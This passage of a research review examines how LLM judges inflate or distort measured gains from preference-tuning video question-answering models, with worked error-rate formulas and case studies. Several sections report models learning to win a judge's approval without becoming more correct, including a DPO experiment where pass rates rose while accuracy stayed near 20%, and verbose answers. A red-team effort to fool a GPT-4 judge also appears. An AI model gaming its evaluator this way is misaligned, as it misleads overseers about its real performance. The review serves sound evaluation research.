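| Correct answers add details missing from references | 0.8 | 0.1 | 44 | 4.5 | 48.5% | −1.5 points |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.25 | 44 | 11.25 | 55.25% | 5.25 points |

The measured gain is more than twice the true gain in one case and has the wrong sign in another. When both changes happen together, it is almost exactly right, but only by luck. The full formula is

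$$m_B - m_A = (t_A-f_A)(p_B-p_A) + (t_B-t_A)\,p_B + (f_B-f_A)(1-p_B)$$

The product (t_A − f_A)(p_B − p_A) is the true gain as shrunk by the judge's errors, 4 points here. The rest comes from changes in the judge's error rates. Even if accuracy had stayed at 50%, the same rise in f would have produced a measured gain of 7.5 points. Small changes in the error rates matter too, because true gains are often small. A fall in t from 0.9 to about 0.83 would be enough to hide the whole improvement.

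A validation study that pools both models' answers can easily miss this. In the case where f rises to 0.25, the judge grades about 87% of the pooled answers correctly, with a kappa of 0.73. That kappa is close to the 0.74 between the judge and the resident in the surgical study, yet the measured gain is more than twice the true one.

### Evidence that error rates differ

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) reports a similar distortion in a text experiment. Six models answered questions about cities, films and scientists that do not exist, and follow-up prompts then put the models under different kinds of pressure. An automatic scorer marked whether each response made an unsupported claim. Its F1 score, a common measure of accuracy, was 0.916 across all prompts, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another.

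To measure how scoring errors affect a comparison, Crayton had a separate language model label 300 matched cases. By the automatic scorer's labels, a prompt expressing certainty raised unsupported claims by 9.3 percentage points over a neutral prompt. The other model's labels gave a rise of 2.3 points, which was not clearly different from zero. Two other comparisons had the same direction under both sets of labels. The study compares prompts rather than models, and no person checked the labels. The false-alarm rates come from only 48 responses per prompt, too few to show that the rates differ between prompts.

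*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports that two judges reversed the ranking of two models on biology questions from the text benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judges scored it 12.7 and 11.5 points lower than Qwen. On mathematics questions, where the models were almost equally accurate, the same judges scored Qwen 4.6 and 3.8 points higher.

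Both judges were poor at the biology task, with t − f values of 0.09 and 0.18 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 and 0.53 on Qwen's. The judge in the Moment-Video study did much better. The counts for that study's first annotator give a t − f of about 0.86, although the annotator checked only agreement with the reference. A strong judge with good references is therefore unlikely to produce a reversal as large as Fiedler's, but much less distortion is enough to erase a gain of a few points.

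The direction of the errors can also vary between groups of answers, as Feng and colleagues found in their study of short text questions. They compared four rules for estimating how likely an answer is to be correct, testing each of the six pairs of rules on eight groups of answers. For each of these 48 combinations, they checked whether a judge's systematic errors pushed the comparison towards or away from the result that human labels gave. A judge that graded on a five-point scale pushed it away from the human result in 29 combinations with DeepSeek and in 21 with MiniMax. A judge that only chose an error category, which a fixed table then turned into a score, did so in 4 with either model.

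Judge errors that work against the result from human grading don't always reverse it. On the pooled answers from the pilot study, all the judges chose the same confidence rule as people did, but some chose differently within smaller groups. In one such group, Feng and colleagues kept the DeepSeek judge's errors but shuffled them among similar answers. The judge's wrong choice recurred in only 8.2% of the shuffles, so it depended on which answers the errors affected. Averaging repeated runs would not help, because systematic errors recur in every run. These results concern confidence rules rather than models, and the eight groups overlap, so the counts can't be used to estimate how often a comparison between two video models would give the wrong result.

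One likely cause of unequal errors is that some models make the same mistakes as the reference. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) graded models by whether they agreed with another model's answers, much like using model-written references. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the one that supplied the answers, especially models from the same family, because they shared some of its mistakes. It also understated the accuracy of better models. If a model writes a video benchmark's references and people don't correct them, models related to it may have a higher f than others.

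A judge sometimes picks the better model but misjudges the size of the gap. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a judge and a human rater both preferred code that a language model had cleaned up, but the gap in the judge's scores was 2.8 times the gap in the rater's. That comparison used only 20 pairs and one rater.

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that a judge's error rates on one system do not necessarily hold for another. Validating the judge on an SFT model's answers therefore doesn't establish t and f for the tuned model, even if the judge and the questions stay the same.

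### Why preference tuning is likely to change the error rates

Developers often let a judge choose the better answer in each training pair, as Zhang, Gui and colleagues did with ChatGPT. The judge's errors then become part of the training data.

Suppose a developer uses the judge and SFT model from the example above, and randomly pairs answers the judge accepts with answers it rejects. Of the accepted answers, 90% are correct, and of the rejected ones, 90% are wrong. So 81% of the pairs favour a correct answer over a wrong one, and 1% do the opposite. In the other 18%, both answers are correct or both are wrong, so these pairs can't teach the model to be right more often. They can only teach it whatever made the judge accept one answer and reject the other.

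When both answers in a pair are wrong, the model learns to make the kind of mistake the judge accepts, so f rises. When both are correct, it learns to phrase correct answers in ways the judge is more likely to accept, so t may rise. Both changes inflate the measured gain if the same judge, or a similar one, later grades the benchmark. Harder questions produce more pairs with two wrong answers. If the SFT model were right only 20% of the time, these pairs would make up about 30% of the total.

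A fall in t is more likely when the two judges use different criteria. For example, if a judge that rewards detail picks the training pairs, a stricter judge might mark the tuned model down for details that the references lack.

These effects matter because a language model's errors as a judge are not random. Judges have accepted apologies and plausible inventions and have favoured answers in the style of the reference, and a model can learn to produce all of these. Random errors would matter much less because they would largely cancel out. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained a model by reinforcement learning and deliberately added errors to its rewards. The model's best test result was 0.892 with 5% of the rewards flipped in each direction and 0.869 with 30% flipped. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives a condition for this kind of training, which improves correctness when t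 is greater than f and worsens it when f is greater.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a small model answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without a reference, and trained on the resulting pairs with DPO. After training, the judge's pass rate had risen from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed near 20%. The judge's false acceptance rate rose from 65% to 91%. Since about 80% of the answers were wrong, this increase accounts for about 20 of the 22 points by which the pass rate rose. When Zhou instead chose the pairs by exact match with the correct answer, the pass rate showed no such inflation, which suggests that the judge, rather than DPO, was the cause.

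*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) found a similar pattern with reinforcement learning. Judges accepted more answers, but average accuracy never rose by more than four points.

Text-only judges of video answers usually have a reference, so they are less likely to accept wrong answers. Zhou also kept accuracy low by preventing the model from reasoning before it answered. When the model could reason, the gap was much smaller because the judge had fewer wrong answers to accept. The figures therefore show that preference tuning can raise f, but not how much it raises f in video models.

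Some evidence also suggests that using a judge to select training examples produces better models. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 66 models on text data to compare examples chosen by judges with examples chosen at random. All four evaluation judges rated the models trained on the judges' choices higher, even after the researchers adjusted for length and formatting, so the benefit was not limited to one judge's preferences. But all four evaluators were language models and may share some biases, so the study doesn't establish how much of the improvement was in correctness.

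The risk is greatest when the same judge helps produce a system's output and then grades it. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) showed this in text search, where systems that used an evaluator to rank their results scored higher with that evaluator than with human labels.

### How a cutoff magnifies small shifts

Many judges score answers from 1 to 5, and researchers then convert the scores to an accuracy by counting, for example, every score of 3 or more as correct. An invented set of 100 answers shows the effect of this conversion. In each of the last three rows, the scores of 20 answers rise by one point.

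| Change | Scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 | Average score | Accuracy, cutoff 3 | Accuracy, cutoff 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 40, 20, 20, 10 | 2.8 | 50% | 30% |
| Twenty 2s become 3s | 10, 20, 40, 20, 10 | 3.0 | 70% | 30% |
| Twenty 3s become 4s | 10, 40, 0, 40, 10 | 3.0 | 50% | 50% |
| Twenty 4s become 5s | 10, 40, 20, 0, 30 | 3.0 | 50% | 30% |

The average rises by 0.2 each time, but accuracy rises by 20 points or not at all, depending on whether the answers cross the cutoff.

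A change in style can therefore have a large effect on measured accuracy if many wrong answers score just below the cutoff. In the worked example, f rises from 0.1 to 0.25 if 15% of the tuned model's wrong answers move from a 2 to a 3. That raises its average score by less than 0.07, but its measured accuracy by 6.75 points.

Schools have the same problem when they report the share of pupils who reach a passing score. REL Midwest's *Connecting Research to Practice*, a brief for educators based on a 2009 conference, describes a school where every pupil improves by the same amount, and the share who pass rises by 5 or 17 percentage points, depending on the cutoff. In another example, two groups improve equally, but the gap between their pass rates shrinks by 7 points with one cutoff and grows by 6 with another.

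The ranking of systems is often more stable than the size of the gaps between them. In *EverydayBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on everyday digital work, 54% of runs passed with a cutoff of 75%, 32% with 85% and 7% with 95%. The ranking changed little between cutoffs of 75% and 90%, but one system ranked 17th by average score and 8th by pass rate at the 85% cutoff.

Asking the judge for a yes or no doesn't remove the cutoff. Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, models such a verdict as a score on a hidden scale with a single cutoff, so changes that don't cross the cutoff don't affect the verdict. He constructed 14 such changes in the scores of a judge of mathematics and science answers. None showed up in the yes-or-no verdicts, but all of them did with three grades. Even a finer scale can't distinguish real improvement from training that makes answers more pleasing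 to the judge if both change the scores in the same way. Telling them apart requires evidence from outside the judge.

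## What the evidence says about preference-tuned video models

LLaVA-Hound, which Zhang, Gui and colleagues tuned with ChatGPT's scores, is the best-documented case of a judge helping to train a video model and then grading it. The paper appeared in April 2024, and a revised version was presented at the NAACL conference in 2025. The model and its judge, GPT-3.5, are now old, but the paper gives enough detail to trace where the measured gain came from, and several later projects reused its training pairs.

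### How ChatGPT's scores became training pairs

LLaVA-Hound is based on Video-LLaVA, an open video model. Zhang and colleagues produced the SFT model by training Video-LLaVA on GPT-4V's captions of 900,000 videos, and then on questions and answers, including 240,000 that ChatGPT had written from the captions.

For preference tuning, the researchers had the SFT model answer 20,000 of the video questions six times each, with enough randomness for the answers to vary. ChatGPT scored every answer from 1 to 5 using the reference answer and the caption. For each question, the researchers randomly picked one answer that scored 3 or more as the better one and one that scored below 3 as the worse one. They dropped questions whose six answers all scored 3 or more or all scored below 3, which left about 17,000 pairs. The scoring cost less than $20, whereas an earlier project paid $3,000 for 10,000 human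 preferences.

One question was about the second symbol drawn on a sheet of paper. The caption said it was a yen sign, so ChatGPT gave "dollar sign" 2 out of 5. A preference pair based on that score teaches the model something true about the video if the caption is right. When people checked 75 of the captions, they found false statements in 14 and omissions in 8. One caption described a truck as approaching when it was driving away. The reference answers came from the same captions, so ChatGPT would probably have given a higher score to an answer that repeated the mistake.

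Every pair has one answer on each side of the cutoff. A 3 can therefore be the preferred answer, just as a 5 can, but no pair ranks a 5 above a 3. Training rewarded the model for getting answers over the cutoff but not for improving them further. A diagram in the paper contradicts the text by showing the highest-scoring answer paired with the lowest, but those pairs would also have one answer on each side of the cutoff.

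### Testing with the judge that chose the training pairs

Zhang and colleagues built their own benchmark much as they had built the training data. They took 2,000 videos from each of seven collections, and ChatGPT wrote three questions about each video from its caption. ChatGPT then graded the models' answers using the caption and the reference answer, and a score of 3 or more counted as correct. According to the April 2024 version of the paper, they used the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 for this test because it had also scored the training answers.

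Any of the judge's preferences that the model had learned could therefore raise its score. The researchers also used this benchmark to choose their best model before running the standard tests, so the judge's grades affected that choice.

The table shows the results. The first three collections also supplied training videos.

| Collection | SFT accuracy | DPO accuracy | Gain in accuracy | Gain in mean score | Mean-score gain not explained by the cutoff |
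|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActivityNet | 66.6% | 76.6% | 10.0 points | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| VIDAL | 60.5% | 70.1% | 9.6 points | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| WebVid | 71.1% | 79.8% | 8.8 points | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| MSVD | 67.0% | 73.6% | 6.7 points | 0.03 | −0.04 |
| MSRVTT | 57.8% | 68.3% | 10.5 points | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| TGIF | 66.1% | 74.0% | 7.9 points | 0.05 | −0.03 |
| Something-Something V2 | 35.1% | 48.9% | 13.8 points | 0.30 | 0.16 |

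The last column is a calculation from the published figures. For whole-number scores from 1 to 5, the mean is

$$\bar{s} = 1 + P(s\ge 2) + P(s\ge 3) + P(s\ge 4) + P(s\ge 5)$$

P(s ≥ 3) is the share of answers that score 3 or more, which is also the accuracy. On ActivityNet, accuracy rose by 10 percentage points, which adds 0.10 to the mean score. The mean rose by 0.13, so all other changes in the scores added only 0.03.

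On MSVD and TGIF, the mean score rose by less than the gain in accuracy alone would have produced. The tuned model had more answers at 3 or above, but it must also have had fewer 4s and 5s or more 1s. Training pairs that only separate answers at the cutoff would be expected to have this effect. The extra 3s may still be deserved, because an answer that goes from wrong to barely right also moves from 2 to 3. But the improvement looks larger in accuracy than in mean score.

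A second training run reproduced the gain. As the first step of their own method, Ahn, Choi and colleagues (*ISR-DPO*, 2025) tuned the same SFT model on the same pairs. Their model's accuracy was within about one point of LLaVA-Hound's on all seven collections.

For the whole ActivityNet gain to be false, the judge would have to grade the tuned model's answers very differently from the SFT model's. Suppose 60% of the SFT model's answers were correct, and that tuning changed neither this share nor how often the judge accepted correct answers. A ten-point gain would then require the judge to accept an additional quarter of the wrong answers. Zhou's mathematics experiment produced a rise of about that size, but its judge had no reference or caption. A rise that large seems less likely here, though part of the gain could still be false.

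### Results under three versions of GPT-3.5

Zhang and colleagues also ran the Video-ChatGPT protocol on three standard datasets, where the judge has no caption. They repeated the grading with three versions of GPT-3.5.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | SFT average | DPO average | Average gain | Gain on MSVD-QA | Gain on MSRVTT-QA | Gain on TGIF-QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 74.8% | 82.0% | 7.2 points | 2.9 | 8.3 | 10.5 |
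| June 2023 | 62.7% | 70.8% | 8.1 points | 5.0 | 11.4 | 7.9 |
| November 2023 | 67.8% | 77.6% | 9.9 points | 5.0 | 12.6 | 12.0 |

The DPO model ranked first and the SFT model second with every version of the judge. But changing the version moved the SFT model's average by as much as 12 points, more than preference tuning did. The SFT model scored higher with the March judge than the DPO model did with the June judge, so two papers that used different versions could reach opposite conclusions about the same two models. Zhang and colleagues note that many papers didn't name the version.

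The March version, which had chosen the training pairs, gave the smallest gain. Its gain would be expected to be the largest if LLaVA-Hound had mainly learned its quirks, but the March version was also the most lenient, which left the least room for improvement. After tuning, the share of rejected answers fell by 29% with the March judge, 22% with the June judge and 31% with the November judge. By this measure, the March version's gain is close to the largest. All three judges are also versions of GPT-3.5, so they may share many faults, such as giving credit for apologies.

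The mean scores make the tuning look better here than on the researchers' own benchmark. With the June judge, they rose by 0.21 on MSVD-QA, 0.35 on MSRVTT-QA and 0.16 on TGIF-QA. This protocol's yes-or-no verdict is separate from the score, so accuracy can rise without answers crossing a score cutoff.

The tuned model also did better on Next-QA, a dataset that Zhang and colleagues added in the NAACL version. Accuracy rose from 60.6% to 74.3%. The judge was again GPT-3.5, so the result extends the finding to new questions but not to a different kind of judge.

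### Training on the reference answers lowered the score

Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they trained the model to prefer the references to its own answers. In this method, called self-play, the reference is always the better answer in a pair and the model's own answer is always the worse one. Compared with the SFT model, accuracy fell by 2.5 points on ActivityNet, 4.2 on VIDAL and 3.2 on WebVid, and mean scores fell by about 0.2. This suggests that the gains from DPO didn't come simply from learning to write like the references, though self-play isn't an exact test of that explanation.

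Imitating the references was therefore not enough to raise the score, even with a judge that grades against references. This is good evidence against the simplest form of the echo explanation. But self-play didn't use the judge's preferences, so it can't show whether learning those preferences raises the score. The SFT model had also already trained on reference answers of this kind, and self-play may have failed because pushing the model further from its own wording damaged otherwise good answers.

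In another experiment, the SFT model sampled up to 64 answers to each MSRVTT question, and the DPO model picked one. Accuracy rose from 43.3% with one sampled answer to about 62% with 64. The SFT model scored 57.8% when it always gave its most probable answer, and the DPO model scored 68.3% when it wrote its own answers. The DPO model had evidently learned to recognise answers the judge would accept. Because the same judge graded every condition, these results don't show whether the DPO model understood the videos better or was just better at predicting the judge's grades.

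Two examples from the paper show how the answers changed. In the first, the question is what moves a plastic glass into a bowl, and the reference is "bird". The SFT model's answer was a person's hand, and the DPO model's was a parrot, which is a correction if the reference is right. In the second, the question is what a cartoon show is about, and the reference is "superhero". The SFT model's answer included an invented speech bubble. The DPO model's answer was that the show appeared to be about adventure and exploration, which leaves out the speech bubble but is vague enough to be hard to contradict.

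Zhang and colleagues recommend treating scores on their benchmark as "indicative rather than definitive" because nobody corrected the captions or questions. They advise following the benchmark with a human evaluation but don't report one for their SFT and DPO models.

### Gains that nearly vanish in multiple choice

A multiple-choice test gives some indication of whether a tuned model understands videos better, because a script can grade it. Wang, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation*, reported both kinds of result for the same models. They trained a reward model called UnifiedReward to assess images and videos, then used it to choose pairs for preference tuning.

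UnifiedReward receives the video, but much of what it learned about judging answers to video questions came from text. Its training data for that task was LLaVA-Hound's 17,000 pairs and their 34,000 scores, all from ChatGPT. On 1,000 further examples from the same source, it was 84.0% accurate, compared with 48.2% for its base model. These figures measure how well it reproduces ChatGPT's preferences, not how often it is right about the video.

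To make new pairs, LLaVA-Video-7B wrote ten answers to each question. UnifiedReward compared them two at a time, which gave five winners and five losers, and then scored all ten. The highest-scoring winner and the lowest-scoring loser became the pair, whereas Zhang and colleagues picked theirs at random from each side of the cutoff.

Wang and colleagues compared the result with tuning on LLaVA-Hound's pairs and with TPO, another preference-tuning method for video. The table shows the change in percentage points from the untuned LLaVA-Video-7B. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 graded the answers on the first three tests, and the other three tests are multiple choice.

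| Source of training pairs | MSRVTT | MSVD | TGIF | LongVideoBench | MLVU | Video-MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Hound | +4.0 | +3.1 | +3.0 | −0.1 | +0.9 | −0.3 |
| TPO | +2.2 | +2.9 | +1.8 | +0.1 | +1.7 | +0.4 |
| UnifiedReward | +12.2 | +8.6 | +7.8 | +0.3 | +1.4 | +0.2 |

UnifiedReward raised the open-ended scores by an average of 9.5 points, but the multiple-choice scores by only 0.6. TPO raised them by 2.3 and 0.7, respectively. UnifiedReward therefore looks about four times as effective as TPO on the open-ended tests, but their gains on the multiple-choice tests are nearly the same.

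Wang and colleagues interpret the small multiple-choice changes as a sign of robustness, because the training pairs included no multiple-choice questions and tuning did not hurt performance on them. This is reasonable, but the small changes also suggest that the open-ended gains don't reflect a much better ability to recognize what happens in a video. That ability should have helped with at least some multiple-choice questions. Video length doesn't explain the difference between the two formats, because the gain on Video-MME's short videos was only 0.1 points.

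Tuning may instead have improved how the model expresses information it could already extract from the video. A model might select "guitar" from a list but write "a man performing on stage" when the question is open-ended. If tuning makes it name the guitar, its open-ended answers become more correct while its multiple-choice score stays the same. Tuning may also have made the model's wrong answers more likely to be accepted by GPT-3.5. Both explanations fit the table, and only checking the answers against the videos could show how much each contributed.

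The untuned scores also suggest that the form of an answer matters. With the same version of GPT-3.5 as judge, LLaVA-Video-7B averaged 58.1% on the three open-ended tests, almost ten points below the older LLaVA-Hound SFT model. Tuning with UnifiedReward raised its average to 67.7%, about the same as the SFT model's. The older model may understand short clips better, or it may write answers in a form that the judge scores higher. The two papers may have used different prompts and numbers of frames, so this comparison is weaker than the ones within each paper.

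LLaVA-Hound's preference pairs raised LLaVA-Video's open-ended average by 3.4 points and that of LLaVA-Hound's own SFT model by 9.9 points under the same judge. One likely reason is that the pairs consist of the SFT model's answers, so they correct mistakes that model tends to make, and LLaVA-Video may make different ones.

### Choosing the pairs with the video

Ahn and colleagues used the video to choose the preferred answers. After an initial round of training on LLaVA-Hound's pairs, their model generated its own training data in repeated rounds. In each round, it wrote two answers to each of the same 17,000 questions and described each video, building on its previous description. It then used the video and the description to choose the better answer, and trained on the result.

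They added the description because they found that a model judging its own answers relied too much on its knowledge of language and preferred longer answers. To measure the description's effect, they also trained a version that judged from the video alone. The table shows accuracy on Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, where the judge reads a caption and a reference.

| Collection | After the first step | Final model, judging without a description | Final model, judging with a description |
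|---|---|---|---|
| ActivityNet | 75.6% | 82.0% | 83.0% |
| VIDAL | 70.1% | 76.7% | 79.0% |
| WebVid | 80.7% | 87.2% | 88.1% |
| MSVD | 74.3% | 78.7% | 80.4% |
| MSRVTT | 68.2% | 73.4% | 75.4% |
| TGIF | 73.6% | 77.1% | 78.6% |
| Something-Something V2 | 48.9% | 54.3% | 54.7% |

The description added between 0.3 and 2.3 points. If both versions started from the same first step, the version without the description achieved about 80% of the total improvement.

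Comparison with human choices showed a much larger difference between the two ways of judging. Ahn and colleagues recruited 15 annotators for each of 100 questions and gave them the video and two answers. The model agreed with the annotators 75% of the time when it had the description and 59% when it didn't. With 100 questions, 59% is not clearly better than the 50% expected by chance.

A judge whose choices only slightly resembled people's still produced training data that raised the benchmark score by more than five points on average. A model can learn from such weak preferences if their errors are random. But the score may also have risen because the benchmark favored something other than correctness, such as length. The human check can't settle this because it measured the quality of the judging, not whether the final models' answers were right.

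In one of the paper's examples, the model's answer became more accurate but also longer. The question was why a video recommends lip gloss over lipstick, and the reference answer cites on-screen text saying that lip gloss is easier to touch up. After one round, the model answered that lip gloss was easier to apply and less messy. After nine rounds, it quoted the on-screen text correctly but added several sentences of irrelevant detail and assumptions, which Ahn and colleagues call "verbosity hallucination". A text-only judge could credit the quotation and miss the additions.

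In another example, the reference answer is that an athlete is doing the long jump. The model trained without descriptions wrote a long account of a sprint, while the one trained with them mentioned the jump and the sandpit. A text-only judge could tell the two answers apart because the sprint contradicts the reference. On every dataset, GPT-4 preferred the model trained with descriptions when it compared both models' answers with the references. Ahn and colleagues' training therefore used the video, but their automatic tests relied on text.

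In *Oracle-RLAIF*, Shi, Glatt and colleagues (2025) used a separate multimodal model to rank several answers by quality and relevance to the video. Their method uses reinforcement learning, not DPO. It orders the answers by the probability that the model being trained assigns to them, compares this order with the separate model's ranking, and penalises mistakes near the top of that ranking most heavily.

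This method avoids the gaps in a caption but treats the ranking as ground truth. If the ranking model places a plausible answer above one that matches the frames, training passes that mistake on to the video model. Shi and colleagues report that their method outperformed an earlier one that trained a reward model to score answers. They applied both methods to the same SFT model, so the comparison of training methods is fair. They would need to grade the same answers in several ways to find out how much either gain depended on the judge.

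### Keeping the answer fixed and changing the video

*PaMi-VDPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to train on preferences without a judge. The model learns to assign the same answer a higher probability with the original clip than with an altered one, rather than comparing two answers to one video. Because the wording is identical in both cases, the model can't reduce its training loss by writing in a more pleasing style.

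The altered clip might be another part of the same video, or the same clip with its frames shuffled. If the altered clip still supports the answer, the model can learn to doubt a correct answer. For example, shuffling the frames doesn't change the colour of a car. PaMi-VDPO therefore uses two altered clips for each question and gives more weight to the one that changes the model's output more. With only one altered clip, average accuracy on general multiple-choice tests fell from 67.0% to 65.9%.

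For comparison, Ding and colleagues also trained a model with ordinary DPO. GPT-4o scored its candidate answers from the question, the reference and the answer, without the video. Answers scoring above 4 were used as preferred answers and those scoring below 3 as rejected ones. They also ran DPO on LLaVA-Hound's preference pairs. All the models were trained from LLaVA-OneVision-7B.

| Training | VideoHallucer, overall | EventHallusion, yes-or-no questions | EventHallusion, descriptions | General multiple choice |
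|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.5% | 61.3% | 33.2% | 67.0% |
| SFT | 50.1% | 66.0% | 30.7% | 68.0% |
| DPO, pairs scored by GPT-4o | 51.2% | 69.9% | 31.7% | 67.6% |
| DPO, LLaVA-Hound's pairs | 50.3% | 66.6% | 34.8% | 67.3% |
| PaMi-VDPO | 53.8% | 67.9% | 38.5% | 68.2% |

VideoHallucer and EventHallusion test whether models claim to see things that aren't in the video. VideoHallucer and one part of EventHallusion consist of yes-or-no questions, so grading them doesn't involve comparing long answers with references. Training on either set of text-scored pairs improved these results. This is the best evidence that preferences from a text-only judge can make a video model more accurate, and not just raise the judge's scores.

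The improvements were mostly modest. DPO with GPT-4o's pairs added 8.6 points on EventHallusion's yes-or-no questions, but SFT on the same underlying data added 4.7. On general multiple choice, DPO with those pairs did slightly worse than SFT. A model can also gain on some hallucination tests by answering "no" more often. This may have happened on VideoHallucer, which pairs a basic question with a misleading one. DPO with GPT-4o's pairs raised accuracy on the misleading questions from 60.8% to 66.2% but lowered it on the basic ones from 84.1% to 81.9%. The overall score, which counts a pair only when both answers are right, still rose, so answering "no" more often can't explain the whole improvement.

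PaMi-VDPO did best on every measure in the table except EventHallusion's yes-or-no questions. Its 5.3-point gain on descriptions calls for more caution because GPT-4o graded the descriptions from text. In one case, the reference described a man sleeping on a gym floor, and PaMi-VDPO's model described a person lying on a weightlifting platform, resting or recovering from a workout. GPT-4o accepted this because both descriptions involved a person at rest. The verdict is defensible, but it shows how much the score depends on how close a match the judge requires.

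### Training that brings answers closer to the references

*POVQA* (Dahal, Ghimire and colleagues, 2025) scored answers by the words they shared with reference answers, without a language-model judge. It tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 239 questions about 12 films. On an F1 scale from 0 to 1, the best score was 0.212 before tuning, 0.550 after SFT, and 0.543 after SFT and DPO. The improvement came from SFT, before preference tuning with DPO.

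On 5,000 multiple-choice questions from TVQA, a dataset about television programmes, the untuned model scored 69.7% and the model after SFT and DPO scored 64.7%. Sampling error is about 1.4 points either way, so the decline is probably real. It occurred even though the tuned model's answers on another dataset had become much more like the references.

This shows that closeness to references and accuracy can move in opposite directions, but not that DPO caused the decline, because Dahal and colleagues don't report a TVQA score for the model after SFT alone. The training set was also tiny, and the model had learned to write explanations and short answers, not to choose from options. Word overlap is a cruder measure than a language model's judgment, since a wrong answer can score points for the words it shares with the reference.

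### The comparison that is still missing

None of these video studies had people grade a model's answers against the videos both before and after preference tuning. A search of 2026 preprints also found no study that used text-only judges, video judges and people to grade the same tuned and untuned video models. Preference tuning raised scores from text-only judges, often by 7 to 12 points, and sometimes improved yes-or-no accuracy too. It is still unknown how much of the gain on open-ended questions reflects more correct answers.

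*TUR-DPO* (2026) compares models after SFT, ordinary DPO and other kinds of preference tuning on text tasks. Two people compared the models' answers to 200 items per task with those of a strong language model. The SFT model won 58.2% of the comparisons in dialogue and 55.9% in summarisation, while the DPO model won 64.7% and 60.5%. This suggests that people preferred the DPO model to the SFT model, but with 200 items, differences this small could be due to chance. Preferences also don't directly measure correctness.

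The study also measured how closely a language-model judge's preferences matched people's. On a scale where 1 means an identical ranking, the correlation was 0.57 for the SFT model's answers, 0.61 for the DPO model's, and 0.68 for those of TUR-DPO, which gives less weight to uncertain training pairs. On these tasks, tuning seems to have made the judge slightly more reliable, the opposite of the result in Zhou's mathematics experiment. But the judges still sometimes rewarded fluent claims with little support, especially about rare people and things.

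## The case for blinded comparisons and human checks

Without human grades from before and after tuning, the evidence that preference-tuned video models improved comes mostly from automatic scores. Some argue that no single automatic score should decide which of two models is better. They would combine methods that make different errors and have people check a sample of answers against the videos.

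### Grading rules written for each question

A reference gives one correct answer, and the judge must decide which differences from it matter. *AutoEval-Video* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reduces this guesswork by providing separate grading rules for each of 327 questions about short YouTube clips. The rules describe the video, list the key points of a correct answer and explain how to grade answers that seem right but are wrong, or seem wrong but are right. They average 303 words, for clips with a median length of 10 seconds.

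A second group of annotators, the red team, then tested the rules by writing answers designed to make the judge, GPT-4, give the wrong verdict. Whenever an answer succeeded, the rule writers read GPT-4's explanation and revised the rules. This continued until the red team ran out of successful attacks, which took three rounds on average. For each success, the red team earned a reward and the rule writers lost part of theirs.

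To test the rules, Chen and colleagues had three experts grade 200 responses and treated their collective decision as correct. The table shows how often GPT-4 and a single person agreed with it.

| Grader | All 200 responses | GPT-4V's responses only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, same general prompt for every question | 87.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4, rules before the red team's attacks | 91.5% | 88.1% |
| GPT-4, final rules | 97.0% | 96.6% |
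| One person | 97.5% | 94.9% |

GPT-4V was the strongest model Chen and colleagues tested, and the general prompt worked much worse on its answers. They explain that a stronger model makes fewer obvious mistakes and writes longer reasoning, so its wrong answers are harder to spot. Under that prompt, unequal grading error rates would have distorted a comparison between GPT-4V and a weaker model. The final rules almost closed the gap, but the GPT-4V sample was small. The paper gives its size as 50, though the percentages fit 59.

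These rules remove many errors in comparing an answer with the reference, but the judge still can't see anything the annotators left out of the description. The red team also had to anticipate mistakes, and a model tuned later may make mistakes it didn't anticipate. Each question cost $28 on average, or about $9,200 for the benchmark, but the rules can be reused for every model.

A judge can also receive question-specific rules together with the video. *AVENUE* (Kim, Jang and Yoo, 2026) uses a similar method to grade models that edit video and sound. For each edit, people verified notes on what should change and what should stay the same. A multimodal judge then checks the original and edited clips against these notes. In video question answering, a judge with both the rules and the video could check details that the rules omit, provided that it uses the frames.

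### Checking an answer claim by claim

A single verdict on a long answer doesn't show which parts were right. *LF-VIDEOQA* (Shaar, Thymes and colleagues, 2026) grades answers claim by claim. Its benchmark has 6,327 questions about what characters in 94 recent films know and believe, with reference answers averaging 61 words. Each question has a list of claims. A complete answer must include the core claims, and it may omit context claims but not contradict them.

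One question is how Gordon's relationship with László has changed by a certain scene in *The Brutalist*. The core claims are that Gordon challenges László's treatment of a young employee and that László orders Gordon off the construction site. The context claims are that the two became working partners and that Gordon's loyalty reached its limit.

A text-only judge labels each claim as asserted, contradicted or omitted. Recall, R, is the share of core claims that the answer asserts. Precision, P, covers all the claims that the answer takes a position on:

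$$R=\frac{\text{core claims asserted}}{\text{core claims}},\qquad P=\frac{\text{claims asserted}}{\text{claims asserted}+\text{claims contradicted}}$$

Suppose a question has three core claims and one context claim. An answer that asserts two core claims and the context claim but contradicts the third core claim has a recall of 67% and a precision of 75%. With both numbers, a reader can tell an incomplete answer from a wrong one, which isn't possible with a yes-or-no verdict.

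The judge checks an answer only against the listed claims. If an answer makes both core claims about Gordon and László but adds a fistfight that never happened, its recall and precision are still 100%. A model can therefore raise its recall by writing more, and it loses marks only if an addition contradicts a listed claim. This matters for preference tuning, which can make answers longer.

Shaar and colleagues tested whether the choice of judge affects the verdicts. Three language models labelled 27,875 claims in answers to 200 questions, and kappa was between 0.71 and 0.78 for each pair. That is fairly good agreement, but all three read the same claims and answers, so they would also agree on a verdict based on a false claim.

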